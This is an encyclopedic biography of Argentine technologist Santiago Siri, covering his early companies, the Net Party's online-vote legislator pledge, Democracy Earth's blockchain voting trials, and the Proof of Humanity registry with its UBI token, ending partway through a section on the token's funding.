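# Santiago Siri: Argentine technologist, founder of Democracy Earth and co-creator of Proof of Humanity

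## Early companies and the Net Party, 2001–2014

Santiago Siri, born in Buenos Aires in 1983, is an Argentine programmer and entrepreneur known for trying to rebuild democratic institutions as software. He worked in video games and internet startups before entering politics. He helped start the Net Party (Partido de la Red), whose legislators were to vote as citizens decided online, and later the nonprofit Democracy Earth and the identity registry Proof of Humanity.

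### Games, personal data and a currency of reputation

Siri's biographies credit him as a co-founder of ADVA, the Argentine association of video game developers. Personal Democracy's *Santiago Siri*, a speaker profile from about 2014, dates the founding to 2001, when he was 17 or 18. ADVA's *About Us* dates it to 2004 and is the better source for the association's founding date. An informal group may have existed earlier, though neither source mentions one.

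His games company, Evoluxion, made Football Deluxe, in which the player runs a soccer club, chooses tactics, negotiates contracts and deals with reporters who respond on video. In January 2005 the publisher Strategy First signed the game for worldwide release. Siri, its executive producer, described Evoluxion as the first game developer in Latin America to obtain a publishing deal. That claim comes from the publisher's promotional announcement, reproduced by Judy (2005) in *'Football Deluxe' Announced*. About twenty years later, three members of Argentina's Chamber of Deputies, Olmos, Castagneto and Cámpora, listed the game among twenty notable Argentine games in *Proyecto de Resolución*. Their list also includes Bola, by the studio Three Melons. Some biographies connect Siri with that studio too, but the deputies credit Bola to the studio alone and Personal Democracy doesn't mention Three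 Melons, so his role there is unclear.

Siri founded his next company, Popego, in 2007 and presented it the following year at TechCrunch50, a startup competition in San Francisco. Popego drew keywords from a person's activity on sites such as Flickr, built a profile of their interests and used it to select information they would probably find relevant. The judges were lukewarm, according to Internet News' *Entrepreneurial Swings, Misses at TechCrunch50* (2008). Kevin Rose, founder of the news-sharing site Digg, called the service unproven and said it would compete with Facebook. The investor Mark Cuban thought other products could copy most of its features.

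In December 2011 Popego made a deal with boo-box, a Brazilian advertising company. Personal Democracy calls it an acquisition, while The Next Web's *Brazil’s boo-box expands to Argentina, partners with Popego to create Grupo 42* (2011) described a merger under a new holding company, Grupo 42, with both firms continuing their own work. Both descriptions may well fit, since boo-box approached Popego and Siri went to work for boo-box as director of innovation.

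The Whuffie Bank was a nonprofit that tried in 2009 to turn online reputation into money. Its name comes from Cory Doctorow's novel *Down and Out in the Magic Kingdom*, set in a world without scarcity. According to VentureBeat, users logged in through Twitter or Facebook and received a balance of "whuffies" that grew as they gained followers and as other people reposted their messages. Users paid each other by announcing the payment in a tweet, which an algorithm detected and recorded. One early user, writing in P2P Foundation's *Whuffie Bank rewards reputation and online generosity*, gave away three whuffies on joining and hoped the currency would help people who share their knowledge online.

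The Whuffie Bank won a place at TechCrunch50, where the judges again had doubts. Reid Hoffman of LinkedIn said that such currencies need institutions to regulate them. He added that reputation depends on context, since he knew people whose judgment of products he admired but whose political views meant nothing to him. The rapper Chamillionaire, also on the panel, asked what he would get.

A whuffie was a forerunner of the token, a unit recorded on a blockchain that can stand for money, a vote or a membership. The Whuffie Bank kept the balances itself instead of on a blockchain, so users had to trust it to keep them accurately. Bitcoin, which went live in the same year, has no central bookkeeper. Thousands of computers each hold a copy of one shared record of payments. They add new payments in batches called blocks, and each block contains a mathematical fingerprint of the block before it.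 Anyone who wanted to change an old payment would have to rebuild every later block faster than the rest of the network adds new ones. A blockchain is a shared record of this kind, designed so that no single operator can alter past entries.

Siri promoted bitcoin from 2011, helping startups, online shops and nonprofits to accept it, and became a partner in the exchange Bitex.la. Personal Democracy calls Bitex.la the largest bitcoin exchange in Latin America, while the World Economic Forum's short profile, *Santiago Siri*, calls it only "leading". Both descriptions read like text that Siri supplied, and neither source gives a trading volume.

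### A legislator who follows an online vote

The Net Party planned to win a seat in the Buenos Aires city legislature and let the public decide how to cast that seat's vote. Voters did not have to agree on taxes or schools. Guido Vilariño, one of the party's organizers, told Adler in *A Political Digital Revolution* that its ideology was "opening up participation".

Siri argued in a TED talk that forms of government follow from communications technology. The printing press, he said, led to the democracies of the 18th century, and the internet is now making them obsolete. Drew Reed summarized the talk in This Big City's *Digital Revolutions*, a report from the party's headquarters on election night in 2013. Siri told Adler that software removes the distance between political theory and practice, because people who write the code are building the system they theorize about. He had a point,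 since the scheme involved political choices that somebody had to settle in code.

The Net Party posted the bills before the city legislature on DemocracyOS, its open-source website, each with a short summary and an analysis of the arguments for and against. The legislature itself published only the original text of a bill and the text it finally passed, according to the World Justice Project, which supported the software with a grant. Anyone who wanted to know what the committees had changed had to go to the building and ask for a copy.

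Anybody could then join the debate, including people who lived outside the city, and the party's legislators promised to read the most relevant comments. Only registered residents could vote, and they could choose yes, no or abstain.

A resident who knew little about a bill could delegate the vote to someone else. This system, in which people choose topic by topic whether to vote directly or delegate, is called liquid democracy. Delegation on DemocracyOS was also transitive, according to Participedia's profile of the party, so delegates could pass on votes they had received. If Ana delegates her votes on the economy to Bruno, and Bruno delegates his to Carla, Carla casts three votes on a tax bill, while Ana still votes for herself on hospitals. Pia Mancini, another of the party's founders, told Adler that nobody can know everything about every law and that it is a lot to ask citizens to vote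 on everything all the time.

The count was meaningful only if each voter had one account, so the party required proof of residence and built a separate program, NetIdentity, to check who people were. These checks guarded against a Sybil attack, in which someone poses as many people by opening many accounts to gain extra votes or payments. If 400 people split 210 to 190 on a bill, one person on the losing side with 21 false accounts can reverse the result. The Whuffie Bank had the same weakness in principle, since a person with fifty Twitter accounts could repost his own messages fifty times. A blockchain does not solve the problem. Bitcoin's record shows what each account holds but not how many people control the accounts, which matters little for payments but a great deal for votes. Checking documents left the Net Party in charge of deciding who could vote. Siri later spent years on other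 methods of proof of personhood, or showing that an account belongs to a real person who has no other account in the system.

Once voting closed, the legislator was to vote in the chamber with the online majority. If the system went down or was hacked, the legislator would abstain until it was running again. This rule was cautious, but it gave a group that expected to lose the online vote a reason to take down the website, since doing so would keep the legislator from voting.

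Reed asked Agustín Frizzera, the party's leading candidate, why anyone should believe that a legislator would keep such a promise. Frizzera answered that the party published its code, so even its worst enemies could follow its every move and would exploit any breach. His answer is persuasive about the legislator's vote, because that vote and the online result would both be public and anybody could compare them. Published code offers less assurance about the online result itself, because it does not prove that the party's server runs that code or that the registered voters are real.

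### Founders and dates

The World Economic Forum introduces Siri as the founder of the Net Party, Personal Democracy calls him a "founding peer", and Angelica Serna, in Americas Quarterly's *Partido de la Red and DemocracyOS*, describes him as one of its "many cofounders". Other accounts name Siri and Esteban Brenman as its two founders. Serna's wording fits the evidence best. Frizzera, who had trained in sociology and urban planning, headed the party's list of candidates in 2013, with Mancini second, and Florencia Polimeni, a former city legislator, was its president. Mancini also became the party's best-known voice abroad through a TEDx talk that was widely shared online.

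Accounts also differ on when the party began. Some put it in April 2012. Serna dates the launch of DemocracyOS to that month and the party to a year later. Participedia dates the official founding to April 2013, with the legally required 4,000 supporters following in August. The group and its software probably date from 2012 and the legal party from 2013. Mancini's account to Adler supports this order. The group first built the website, thinking an existing party might adopt it, then decided it would have to use the site itself to show that it was serious.

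The World Economic Forum also describes the Net Party as the first digital political party to run for election. Reed noted, however, that the party's own homepage cited parties in Germany and Scandinavia that had organized around similar ideas.

### The 2013 election

The party campaigned by towing a giant Trojan horse through the streets of Buenos Aires. The horse stood for the party's plan to get inside the political system and let everyone else in, according to Huck's *Argentina’s Internet Party is building an open-source democracy*. On election night, supporters gathered at its headquarters, which were also the offices of the technology firm Grupo Forty Two, evidently the company that had come out of the Popego deal.

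On October 27, 2013, the party won 1.2 percent of the 1,870,734 valid votes for city legislators but no seats. It came ninth of 23 lists in the official results, published by district in Estadística Ciudad's *Participación Ciudadana. Elecciones 2013* (2014). Reed's more precise figure of 1.16 percent equals about 21,700 votes, which is presumably why some accounts say 21,000 and others 22,000.

Reports disagree about how close the party came to winning a seat. Reed wrote that the legislature had 70 seats and that a seventieth of the vote, about 1.42 percent, would have been enough. By that measure, the party just missed. Serna put the requirement at 3 percent, which was nearly right. The legislature has 60 members and fills half of the seats at each election. Under the D'Hondt method, Argentina's usual formula for proportional representation, the official percentages imply that the last of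 the 30 seats required about 2.8 percent of the vote, more than twice the Net Party's share.

Its support was also stronger in the richer north of the city. The party won 1.9 percent in the district that includes Belgrano and Núñez and 1.7 percent in Palermo, against 0.6 percent in each of two districts in the poorer south. This pattern is ordinary for a new party, but it mattered more for one that proposed to let its online supporters decide how a legislator votes, because those supporters might also be richer than the city as a whole.

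### Objections to binding a representative

Adler asked the founders whether the public is well enough informed to make law. Vilariño replied that legislators are not necessarily well informed either. He argued that they vote as their party tells them to and that their advisers produce arguments for a position already taken, while a citizen online can draw on thousands of advisers with every point of view. This is a fair complaint about party discipline but a weaker defense of online voting, since access to advice does not mean that people take it. Frizzera argued from principle instead, telling Reed that he would respect the will of the people even if it led the city off a cliff.

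Low turnout is a harder objection to answer on principle. If few people vote, the legislator serves only those who log in. About 70 percent of homes in the city had internet access at the time, which left out many residents. Vilariño conceded that ideally everyone would take part. Delegation helps somewhat, because people who ignore a bill can still count toward the result, but only if they have registered and chosen a delegate.

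Frizzera replied by comparing the scheme with the existing legislature. Paraphrasing Tocqueville, he said that the less people participate in government, the easier it is for a small group to take control. His example was a plan for a 12-story shopping mall on an abandoned rail yard. He argued that legislators on the left and the right would back it for campaign donations, while residents on both sides saw no benefit to themselves. The example suits his case unusually well because the project was large, visible and close to people's homes. On an obscure bill that only a few hundred people notice, an organized group could capture the online vote about as easily as a lobby captures a committee.

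Another objection dates back at least to 1774, when Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol that a representative owes them his judgment as well as his effort. A legislator bound by instructions cannot change position after hearing a good argument in the chamber, or accept half of a proposal in return for something else. This was a serious practical problem in Buenos Aires, where bills changed in committee and the changes did not appear online. The party could not tell from a vote on the original text whether a majority supported an amended one, unless it reopened the vote after each change. The World Justice Project's grant included a tool for tracking bills through the committees, which would have eased this problem, but legislators still would not have been free to bargain.

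The party answered that its legislators would bring the best online comments into the debate, and that ordinary legislators do not really deliberate anyway. If Vilariño was right about that, a bound legislator gives up little real debate. Losing room to bargain would matter more, because a party with one seat out of 60 has little influence except what it can negotiate.

### The 2014 trial and the nurses' bill

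Having no seat, the group took its software to the legislature as a whole. In early 2014 the legislature signed an agreement with Democracia en Red, the foundation that developed DemocracyOS, for a public trial named DEMOS. *DemOS* (Gakhal and Insua, 2015) gives the fullest account of the trial. Twelve of the chamber's 13 parties put forward 16 bills, with larger parties allowed more. From November 5 to 18, users rated their interest in each bill at 0, 3, 7 or 10 points. The three leading bills then went to two weeks of debate and voting. Users could also vote on individual articles of a bill, according to LATINNO's *DEMOS*.

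The site drew 13,289 visitors from the city and another 5,800 from neighboring districts. Of these, 6,008 signed up, and about a third of them voted in the second round. Those roughly 2,000 voters were equivalent to less than one in a thousand of the city's 2.56 million eligible voters. Bills from the three politicians most active on Twitter won the first round.

A bill on education spending received 59 percent support. A proposal from the governing party to ban informal parking attendants received 48.6 percent in favor and 49.8 percent against. Even if every second-round voter took part, the margin was only about 25 votes. Gakhal and Insua mention only one requirement for taking part, a free account, so a very small Sybil attack might have reversed the result. The trial did not bind any legislator.

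The third bill, from a small left-wing party, would shorten the working day of nurses in the city's public hospitals, and it became the project's best-known success. Serna wrote that DemocracyOS users cast 6,000 votes for it and that it then passed, although its sponsors had little political sway. Mancini wrote in *The Digital Town Square* that the nurses organized on DemocracyOS and, without striking, forced the city to pass the bill after it had been dormant for years. She added that it drew ten times as many votes and comments as the majority party's version.

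The figure of 6,000 votes is probably a mistake, because it matches the number of people who signed up for the whole trial. Only a third of them voted in the round that decided on the bill. Gakhal and Insua attribute the bill's 97 percent support mostly to the mobilization of the sponsoring party's activists. Parties normally turn out their supporters, so this does not make the votes illegitimate, but it does make the result poor evidence of what the city wanted.

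It is even more doubtful that the online votes influenced the legislature. Serna and Mancini both report that the bill passed, but neither describes the vote in the chamber or explains why the majority came to support it, and Mancini was promoting her own project. Gakhal and Insua do not mention the bill's passage, and they list the link between the online result and the debate inside the legislature as a problem for future trials. The website may have brought attention to the nurses' campaign, and a public count in their favor can only have helped, but no account of the trial offers evidence that legislators changed their position because of the online votes.

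The publicity helped the software more than the party. According to Serna, other parties began using DemocracyOS to track what their constituents wanted, and groups in Mexico, Spain and Tunisia adapted it. In early 2015 its founders set up a nonprofit with money from the California startup accelerator Y Combinator. By then, no Net Party candidate had held a seat, so the pledge had not been tested.

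## Democracy Earth and voting on a blockchain, 2015–2020

### One foundation with two names

Siri founded the nonprofit Democracy Earth with Pia Mancini and Guido Vilariño, and it joined Y Combinator's Winter 2015 group. Y Combinator's *Democracy Earth* gives 2015 as its founding year. The Net Party had tried to win a seat in one legislature, while Democracy Earth had the wider aim of supplying voting software to any organization.

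Sources use two names for the foundation. In September 2015, The Next Web's *How Y Combinator non-profit alum DemocracyOS hopes to upgrade democracy* (2015) called it The DemocracyOS Foundation, with Siri as president. A month later, Software Engineering Daily's *Responsive Government with Santiago Siri* (2015) still introduced him as president of DemocracyOS. By July 2016 the name was Democracy Earth. This was almost certainly the same organization, because the Democracy Earth Foundation's first tax return, reproduced in Civic Intelligence's *Democracy Earth Foundation*, covers a period that began on January 12, 2015, and lists both DemocracyOS and the Y Combinator program among its activities. Some accounts date the founding to 2013, probably because they count from the party's legal founding and first election. DemocracyOS and the party are both older than the foundation, although the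 World Economic Forum's *Democracy Earth Foundation* credits it with starting them.

DemocracyOS remained the name of the original website. The foundation sent $24,841 to South America in 2016 to develop it, according to the foundation's return for that year, available on Civic Intelligence. But the foundation's largest project was now Sovereign, a program that recorded votes on a blockchain.

Siri explained the change of direction in *Democracy Earth* (2016), an interview with Fast Forward, an accelerator for technology nonprofits. He called starting a party in Argentina "a shocking experience" and spoke of death threats, efforts to discredit people and being asked to bribe a federal judge, though he gave no names or details. He did not say outright that this was why he left party politics, but he called corruption the main enemy and a blockchain the way to make sure everybody's vote counted.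 He also hoped for institutions that did not belong to any one country.

Siri's book *Hacktivismo*, which Penguin Random House published in Argentina in 2015 with a first printing of 6,000 copies, was more hopeful. It argued that the internet could "revolutionize power" (The Next Web's rough translation of the subtitle). Siri supported this argument with the story of how DemocracyOS began and with ideas for a 21st-century democracy.

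### Money and awards

Democracy Earth was small. It took in $118,069 in 2015 and $207,993 in 2016, when Fast Forward gave it $67,058 and Siri was its only employee. It won Singularity University's governance challenge in 2016 and an award from MIT Technology Review in 2017, and was a finalist for Fast Company's World Changing Ideas Awards. In a press release, Democracy Earth Foundation (2017) wrongly claimed to be the first nonprofit to graduate from Y Combinator; The Next Web names an earlier one, Watsi.

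The same release announced plans to sell tokens. The return for 2018, also on Civic Intelligence, shows revenue of $53,963, expenses of $437,423 and a new liability of $330,977 labeled "bitcoin offering". The liability was probably money people had paid in advance for tokens, and it seems to have covered most of that year's loss. The Templeton Foundation supported Democracy Earth in 2019. Revenue recovered to $323,495 in 2020, and by the end of 2021 Democracy Earth had no liabilities.

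### How Sovereign worked

The fullest account of the design is Democracy Earth Foundation's *The Social Smart Contract* (2017), a white paper that is part manifesto and part specification. An organization would first write a constitution as a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain and carries out its rules automatically. The constitution would set who could join, how many votes each member received and how members could change the rules. A company might issue one vote per share, and a club might give every member the same number.

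Democracy Earth represented each vote as a token. In 2016 Siri planned to use the satoshi, the smallest unit of bitcoin, because a million of them cost only a few dollars. The foundation then designed its own token, called "vote", which by 2019 ran on a test version of Ethereum, a blockchain built for smart contracts. Members voted by sending tokens to an option on the ballot. When the poll closed, the smart contract returned the tokens so that members could use them on later questions. A poll could also stay open indefinitely, with tokens counting for as long as their owners left them there.

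Sovereign gave voters more control over delegation than DemocracyOS had. A voter could limit a delegate to issues with a certain tag, such as "environment", forbid him to pass her votes on, see how he used them, and overrule him even after he had voted. Clicking to agree with a comment also delegated one vote to its writer. This made delegation easy, but a good comment is weak evidence that its writer should vote on other people's behalf.

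The foundation also wanted to issue votes to everyone on Earth. Each verified person would receive one vote for every 250 blocks added to the bitcoin blockchain, or about 210 a year. Newcomers would start with as many votes as the first member had received, so someone joining 2,500 blocks after the first member would get 10 at once. The white paper described this as a universal basic income and set a target price of $7.25 a vote, the US minimum hourly wage. At that price, a year's votes would have been worth about $1,520.

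A blockchain is meant to fix a weakness of ordinary databases, whose administrators can alter or delete entries without voters ever finding out. The foundation said this had happened in the Net Party's own internal elections in early 2017, when voters' records did not match the server's. It alleged altered votes, erased records, a changed closing date and sudden bans on registered accounts. This is one side's account of a dispute, but the party's system did have this weakness, and publishing its code had not removed it.

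A blockchain has no central administrator, and anyone can add up the votes without asking permission. To rewrite the record, an attacker would need more than half of the network's computing power, as the foundation explained in GovFresh's *Liquid democracy* (2019). An organization could get part of this benefit more simply by publishing a list of digitally signed votes, which voters could check against their own copies. A blockchain also prevents the organization from quietly replacing the list or showing different versions to different people. However, the foundation admitted to GovFresh that Ethereum did not yet have the capacity for a global democracy, and Siri had told Fast Forward that registering an identity could take several hours.

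### Unofficial referendums and a paying customer

The first trial of Sovereign was an unofficial online vote on Colombia's peace agreement with the FARC, a guerrilla group that had fought the state for 52 years. The trial was aimed mainly at Colombians abroad and let people vote separately on seven parts of the agreement or delegate their votes. Colombians rejected the agreement in the official yes-or-no referendum on October 2, 2016. According to the white paper, participants in the online trial voted overwhelmingly against one part, which covered the FARC's participation in politics.

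The trial was worth running because separate questions can show what a single yes or no hides, but its result is hard to interpret. The foundation's tax return mentions "encouraging" more than 10,000 Colombians abroad to take part, which is not a count of votes, and the white paper gives no turnout. Participants were also self-selected, so their objection to the FARC's political role may not have been what decided the official vote. *Digital Plebiscite for Colombia* (Pogrebinschi, 2017) records no government involvement and no power to affect the outcome. The timing is also uncertain. Pogrebinschi places the online vote alongside the official one and the white paper places it afterward, although Siri was already describing the plan in July.

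In 2017 activist groups in Hong Kong used the software for a mock election of the city's leader, who was actually chosen by a committee of about 1,200 people. In its return for that year, on Civic Intelligence, the foundation reported more than 10,000 voters but gave no result. It repeated this description of the same trial in its 2018 return.

Blockstack, a company building blockchain software, became what Siri called Democracy Earth's first customer. Blockstack paid $100,000 a month to application developers, and holders of its tokens helped decide who received the money. A secret trial in September 2018 led to a public one in December. Siri confirmed to the magazine BREAKER that voting power depended on wealth, so a person with 20 percent of the tokens had essentially 20 percent of the vote. Asked how this fitted his egalitarian aims, he said that believers in one vote per token and in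 one vote per person should both be able to express their view in the system. His answer avoids the difficulty, because each organization must choose a rule before it can count votes, and if votes are counted by token, the largest holders can choose the rule.

### Quadratic voting in Colorado

Democracy Earth's best-documented trial took place in the Colorado House of Representatives in spring 2019. The Democrats, who now controlled both chambers, had more spending proposals than money. In an earlier exercise, each lawmaker had picked 10 or 15 bills. This produced a "big blob" of bills with similar totals, Representative Chris Hansen told The Colorado Sun.

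Hansen's colleagues instead used quadratic voting, in which casting n votes on one option takes n squared credits. One vote takes 1 credit, two take 4 and three take 9. With 100 credits, a lawmaker could cast 10 votes on a single bill or 20 votes split evenly across four bills. Lawmakers can still cast more votes on the bills they care about most, but each additional vote on the same bill takes more credits than the last. The tenth takes 19 credits, enough for a first vote on 19 other bills.

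Each of the 41 Democrats received 100 credits to spend on 107 bills, according to BloombergQuint's *A New Way of Voting That Makes Zealotry Expensive*. Nobody put all 100 on one bill, and many spread their votes widely. A bill on equal pay for women came first by a wide margin, and Hansen saw a clear separation between the favorites and the rest. Democracy Earth supplied the interface and handled the logistics with RadicalxChange, a foundation that promotes quadratic voting. Lawmakers kept using the method as a poll in later years, according to RadicalxChange's *Quadratic Voting in Colorado*.

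The trial gave the caucus the ranking it wanted. It does not prove that the ranking was better than one from a simpler method, because the earlier exercise covered different bills and gave lawmakers no way to show how strongly they felt. It also wasn't much of a test for a blockchain, since the organizers knew all 41 voters and nobody needed to prove they were a real person.

Legislators also owe the public an account of how they vote. In January 2024, a Denver court ruled the Colorado legislature's quadratic voting system illegal (Goodland, *The votes are in and here's what Colorado lawmakers want to spend*). RadicalxChange's *Plural Voting in the Colorado State Legislature* drew a lesson about transparency in public bodies from the experience.

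Siri's foundation proposed the rule in its white paper for a different purpose, to stop celebrities from dominating a liquid democracy. A celebrity holding a million delegated votes would have a weight of only 1,000 on any one issue. However, the same formula discourages ordinary delegation. If Ana casts 100 votes herself, they have a weight of 10. If she delegates them to Bruno, who already holds 2,500, they add only about 1 to his weight of 50.

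Quadratic voting is also unusually vulnerable to a Sybil attack. A person who splits 100 credits among 100 false accounts can cast 100 votes on a bill instead of 10. False accounts help the attacker even if they add no credits, whereas under ordinary voting they help only if each adds a vote.

### Security objections

A blockchain protects a vote once it is recorded. Most objections to online voting concern what happens before then, or arise because the record is public and permanent. Several specialists in secure voting considered Siri's system open to manipulation, according to the summary of a WIRED profile in the Social Science Research Council's *Meet Santiago Siri, the Man With a Radical Plan for Blockchain Voting*.

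Election-security researchers usually look first at the voter's own phone or computer. Malicious software can change a choice before the voting program signs and sends it, and the blockchain then preserves the wrong vote. Sovereign offered a partial defense by letting voters look up their votes and override them while the poll was open. But an infected phone can display the choice its owner expects to see, so voters would have to check on a second, clean device. An attack could still succeed if enough of them didn't.

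Secrecy is a harder problem for Siri's design. The white paper listed secrecy first among the conditions for an ideal voting system but conceded that computers keep logs and "cannot guarantee vote secrecy". It left the problem to further research and suggested cryptocurrency methods that hide who paid whom. In January 2019 the foundation told GovFresh that votes were already anonymous because the public record showed only a voter's public key, a string of characters that nobody could trace to a person. That claim contradicts the foundation's identity scheme, in which people would film themselves giving both their names and their public keys. Anyone could use the video to look up that person's votes, unless the foundation added one of the methods it had left for later.

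Without secrecy, voters are exposed to coercion and bribery. Someone who sells their vote can still vote the other way in a polling booth, so the buyer has little reason to pay. On a public blockchain, the buyer can check how the seller voted. The right to override a vote doesn't help much, because an employer can wait until the poll closes, then see who obeyed. The foundation required each person to declare on video when they registered that nobody was forcing them, but that couldn't rule out pressure a month later. The foundation also made votes easier to buy by giving them a target price. Siri told BREAKER that the token had to be tradable and have economic value, partly to fund the foundation's work.

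The permanence that Siri valued also makes mistakes harder to repair. The foundation planned for lost keys by letting witnesses named in a person's video cancel or update the registration, but it had no similar remedy for a ballot that faulty software recorded wrongly. Election officials who doubt a machine's total can recount paper ballots, which are separate evidence of what voters wanted, while a recount on a blockchain adds up the same entries again. The organization could hold a new vote, but only if it discovered the error.

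Siri's general answer was that existing elections are corrupt too. The white paper describes large parties burning or removing ballot boxes, and says that in 2013 the Net Party needed observers throughout Buenos Aires to keep others from stealing its votes. This is a serious point where elections are badly policed. But stealing paper votes across a city takes many people, any of whom may be seen or talk, while one flaw in a popular phone could affect thousands of voters at once. His proposal was more convincing for clubs and online communities, where votes are often public anyway and the main worry is an administrator who cheats.

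### The missing error rate

Siri regarded the voter list as a weak point. He told BREAKER that whoever controls it can delay some registrations, speed up others and completely change the outcome. A blockchain makes changes to the list visible, but somebody still has to check that nobody registers twice.

The foundation's solution was a video of up to three minutes showing the face from the front and both sides. A mathematical fingerprint of the file, stored on the bitcoin blockchain, would prove that nobody had altered it. Existing members would watch pairs of videos and vote on whether they showed the same person, and everyone would record a new video each year. The foundation chose video because it thought judging one required human attention, which would keep out artificial intelligence. It assumed that people recognize faces with 98 percent accuracy.

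Hajialikhani and Jahanara, two computer scientists at Sharif University of Technology in Iran, objected in *UniqueID* (2018) that there was no clear method "with an acceptable error" for comparing the videos. They also warned that AI could fake a face even in a live video call. They were promoting a rival system, in which people would have their biometric data checked in person, but their objection was sound. The 98 percent figure describes a single judgment, and the white paper gave no error rate for the registry as a whole.

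A registry of 10,000 people contains almost 50 million possible pairs. If one person judged each pair and was wrong 2 percent of the time, there would be about a million mistakes. Taking the majority view of three people would cut this to about 59,000 if their errors were independent, but that is unlikely when two faces look alike. The foundation suggested using face-matching software to select the pairs most worth checking. That would save a lot of work, but any duplicate the software missed might never reach a human judge.

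When BREAKER asked how he would identify unique people, Siri said his team was still doing research and called the problem "very tough". Proof of Humanity, the registry he helped launch in 2021, kept the video and added vouching by existing members and a cash reward for exposing false entries.

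## Proof of Humanity and the UBI token, from 2020

### The 2020 review

By 2020 several projects were attempting proof of personhood without relying on a government or a company. *Who Watches the Watchmen?* (Siddarth, Ivliev et al., 2020) compared them. Siri and Paula Berman, his colleague at Democracy Earth, were two of its four authors.

Some projects used puzzles that are easy for people but hard for computers. Puzzles keep out bots, but one person can solve them twice and get two accounts. Idena, which had 4,012 members, dealt with this by having them all solve picture puzzles at the same moment, about once every two weeks. People solved the puzzles with 95 percent accuracy, compared with 60 to 76 percent for AI. At HumanityDAO, members voted on applicants' social media profiles instead. It approved about 640 people but closed in January 2020 after several attacks, including one that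 made applying prohibitively expensive.

The paper concluded that such systems need human judgment and should build on it. It also argued that membership should be worth more to people than they could get by selling it. Partly for this reason, all but one of the projects paid their members a basic income in cryptocurrency or planned to.

The review credited the Kleros team with proposing Proof of Humanity. It praised the plan for combining vouching with a way to settle disputes, but objected that a video selfie would expose members' biometric data.

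### Who built what

Federico Ast and Clément Lesaege founded Kleros, which resolves disputes through paid, randomly drawn online jurors. According to CriptoNoticias (2021), Ast told a conference that the Proof of Humanity registry grew out of a Kleros list separating genuine cryptocurrencies from scams, and that the joint project with Siri began in 2019.

Time's *How Blockchain Could Solve the Problem of Digital Identity*, from January 2022, names Lesaege and Ast as the registry's primary founders and credits Siri with leading work on the UBI token. The Democracy Earth Foundation wrote the token's code. Time had first overstated Siri's role, and its correction the next day described him as a board member and "not the sole founder or lead creator". It is still fair to call him a co-creator of the project, which launched in March 2021, because his foundation had published an early version of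 the video test and the token gave people a reason to register. But Kleros was mainly responsible for the vouching, challenges and juries.

### How a person registers

An applicant submits a name, a short description, a photo and a video a few seconds long. In the video he shows his Ethereum address and declares in English that he is a real human and has not already registered. He also locks up a deposit in ether, Ethereum's currency.

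Somebody already in the registry must then vouch for the applicant. Anyone who vouches for a fake or duplicate applicant loses their own registration. For the next few days, anyone can challenge the application by giving a reason and locking up a deposit of their own. If nobody does, the applicant joins and gets their deposit back. In late 2021, members had to register again after a year, according to Santens's *Proof of Humanity and the Universal Basic Income Coin*.

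A challenge goes to a Kleros jury. Jurors put up a stake in Kleros's own token and lose part of it if they vote against the final result. For the registry's second version, *KIP-71 Court proposal on Gnosis Chain* suggested a fee of about $6.60 per juror and a penalty of a quarter of the minimum stake. These rules reward jurors for predicting what other jurors will decide, and that decision is usually correct but need not be. Siri told Time that there could be up to seven rounds of appeals, with the losing side paying for each.

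A successful challenger gets their own deposit back and receives the applicant's deposit, minus the jurors' fees, according to Proof of Humanity's *Proof Humanity Tutorial (Remove & Challenge)*. Someone who challenges a valid profile loses their deposit.

Siri himself had to register again under these rules after somebody challenged his profile over an error in his video. Ast presented this as equality before the law and asked the conference to imagine Facebook removing Mark Zuckerberg's profile for breaking a rule. The system did treat Siri, one of the best-known people in the project, like anyone else, but it rejected him over a formal mistake even though nobody doubted that he existed or suspected him of having two accounts.

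Most challenges seem to have been of this kind. In *On PoHs ugly judicial underbelly and a way forward*, a post on the project's forum, a critic of Kleros cited Siri's data showing that as many as one in 20 applicants faced a challenge for an incorrect submission, while other challenges were rare. The critic estimated that honest applicants had lost about 80 ETH, equal to several hundred deposits. Nobody could challenge a profile until it had a voucher, so some challengers vouched for strangers with faulty profiles so they could then challenge them. They risked little, since a voucher was not removed over an innocent mistake.

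The critic wanted applicants to be able to correct an error and pay the challenger a tenth of the deposit. Lesaege replied in a later forum debate that without disputes there would be no defense against malicious applicants, and that fewer challenges would mean higher deposits. He was right that somebody has to be paid to look for fakes, but a small reward for spotting a wrong video format would also fund that work, and would cost honest applicants much less.

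### One token an hour

The UBI token went live on March 10, 2021. The program created one token an hour for each registered person and paid it out continuously, so each person received 720 tokens in a 30-day month. CriptoNoticias reported at the launch that 40 percent of the initial supply went to a community treasury.

The token's price was therefore also the hourly rate of the basic income. *On the Proof of Humanity project* (Jaza, 2022), a blog post by someone who had registered, gives a starting price of about $1. By July 2021 the price had fallen to $0.047, and CriptoNoticias put the monthly income at about $34. In September it was $0.039, or about $28 a month. It recovered later that year but was back to about $0.04 by April 2022.

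Registering was expensive by comparison. The table sets the deposit against a month's tokens at prices from the same date.

| Date | Token price | Month's tokens | Deposit | Deposit in months of tokens | Source for prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2021 | $0.12 | $86 | 0.128 ETH ($538) | 6 | Santens |
| January 2022 | $0.07 | $50 | 0.157 ETH (about $400) | 8 | Time |
| April 2022 | $0.04 | $29 | 0.125 ETH (about $400) | 14 | Jaza |

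Successful applicants got the deposit back but not the network fees. In late 2021 these were at least 0.01 ETH, or $42, about half a month's tokens. In April 2022 Jaza put them at about $40, plus another $40 or so for changing money into ether and back, which together came to nearly three months' tokens. Withdrawing the income incurred more fees, which sometimes exceeded a month's tokens. Applicants could ask others to fund their deposit, but without that help, few people poor enough to need $29 a month could have locked up $400 to get it.

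The registry grew quickly at first. It had 5,000 people after two months, according to The Defiant's *Identity is The One Vulnerability Being Exploited Across All Systems*, and 14,000 by January 2022. Siri (2022) said in an October talk, *Universal Basic Income for Humanity*, that almost 20,000 people had received the token.

Siri told Time that the first 14,000 people had accrued over $50 million worth of tokens in 11 months. He must have been using much higher prices than the 7 cents a token was worth at the time. Even if all 14,000 had joined on the first day, they would have accrued about 112 million tokens, worth roughly $8 million at that price.

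### Could the token fund a basic income?

Creating a token costs almost nothing, so the UBI token's value depended on finding buyers. The project tried several ways to attract them. Investors who supplied UBI and other currencies to a shared trading pool earned more UBI, at annual rates of 66 to 73 percent in late 2021. This made the token easier to trade, but the value of the investors' rewards also depended on finding buyers for UBI.

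Other schemes brought in outside money. Investors could deposit ether or a dollar-linked token in a vault, and when they withdrew, half of the interest went to buying and destroying UBI tokens. In October 2021 Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's founder, bought and destroyed about $200,000 worth, cutting the supply by almost 10 percent. The price jumped from $0.04 to over $2 before settling at around $0.12.

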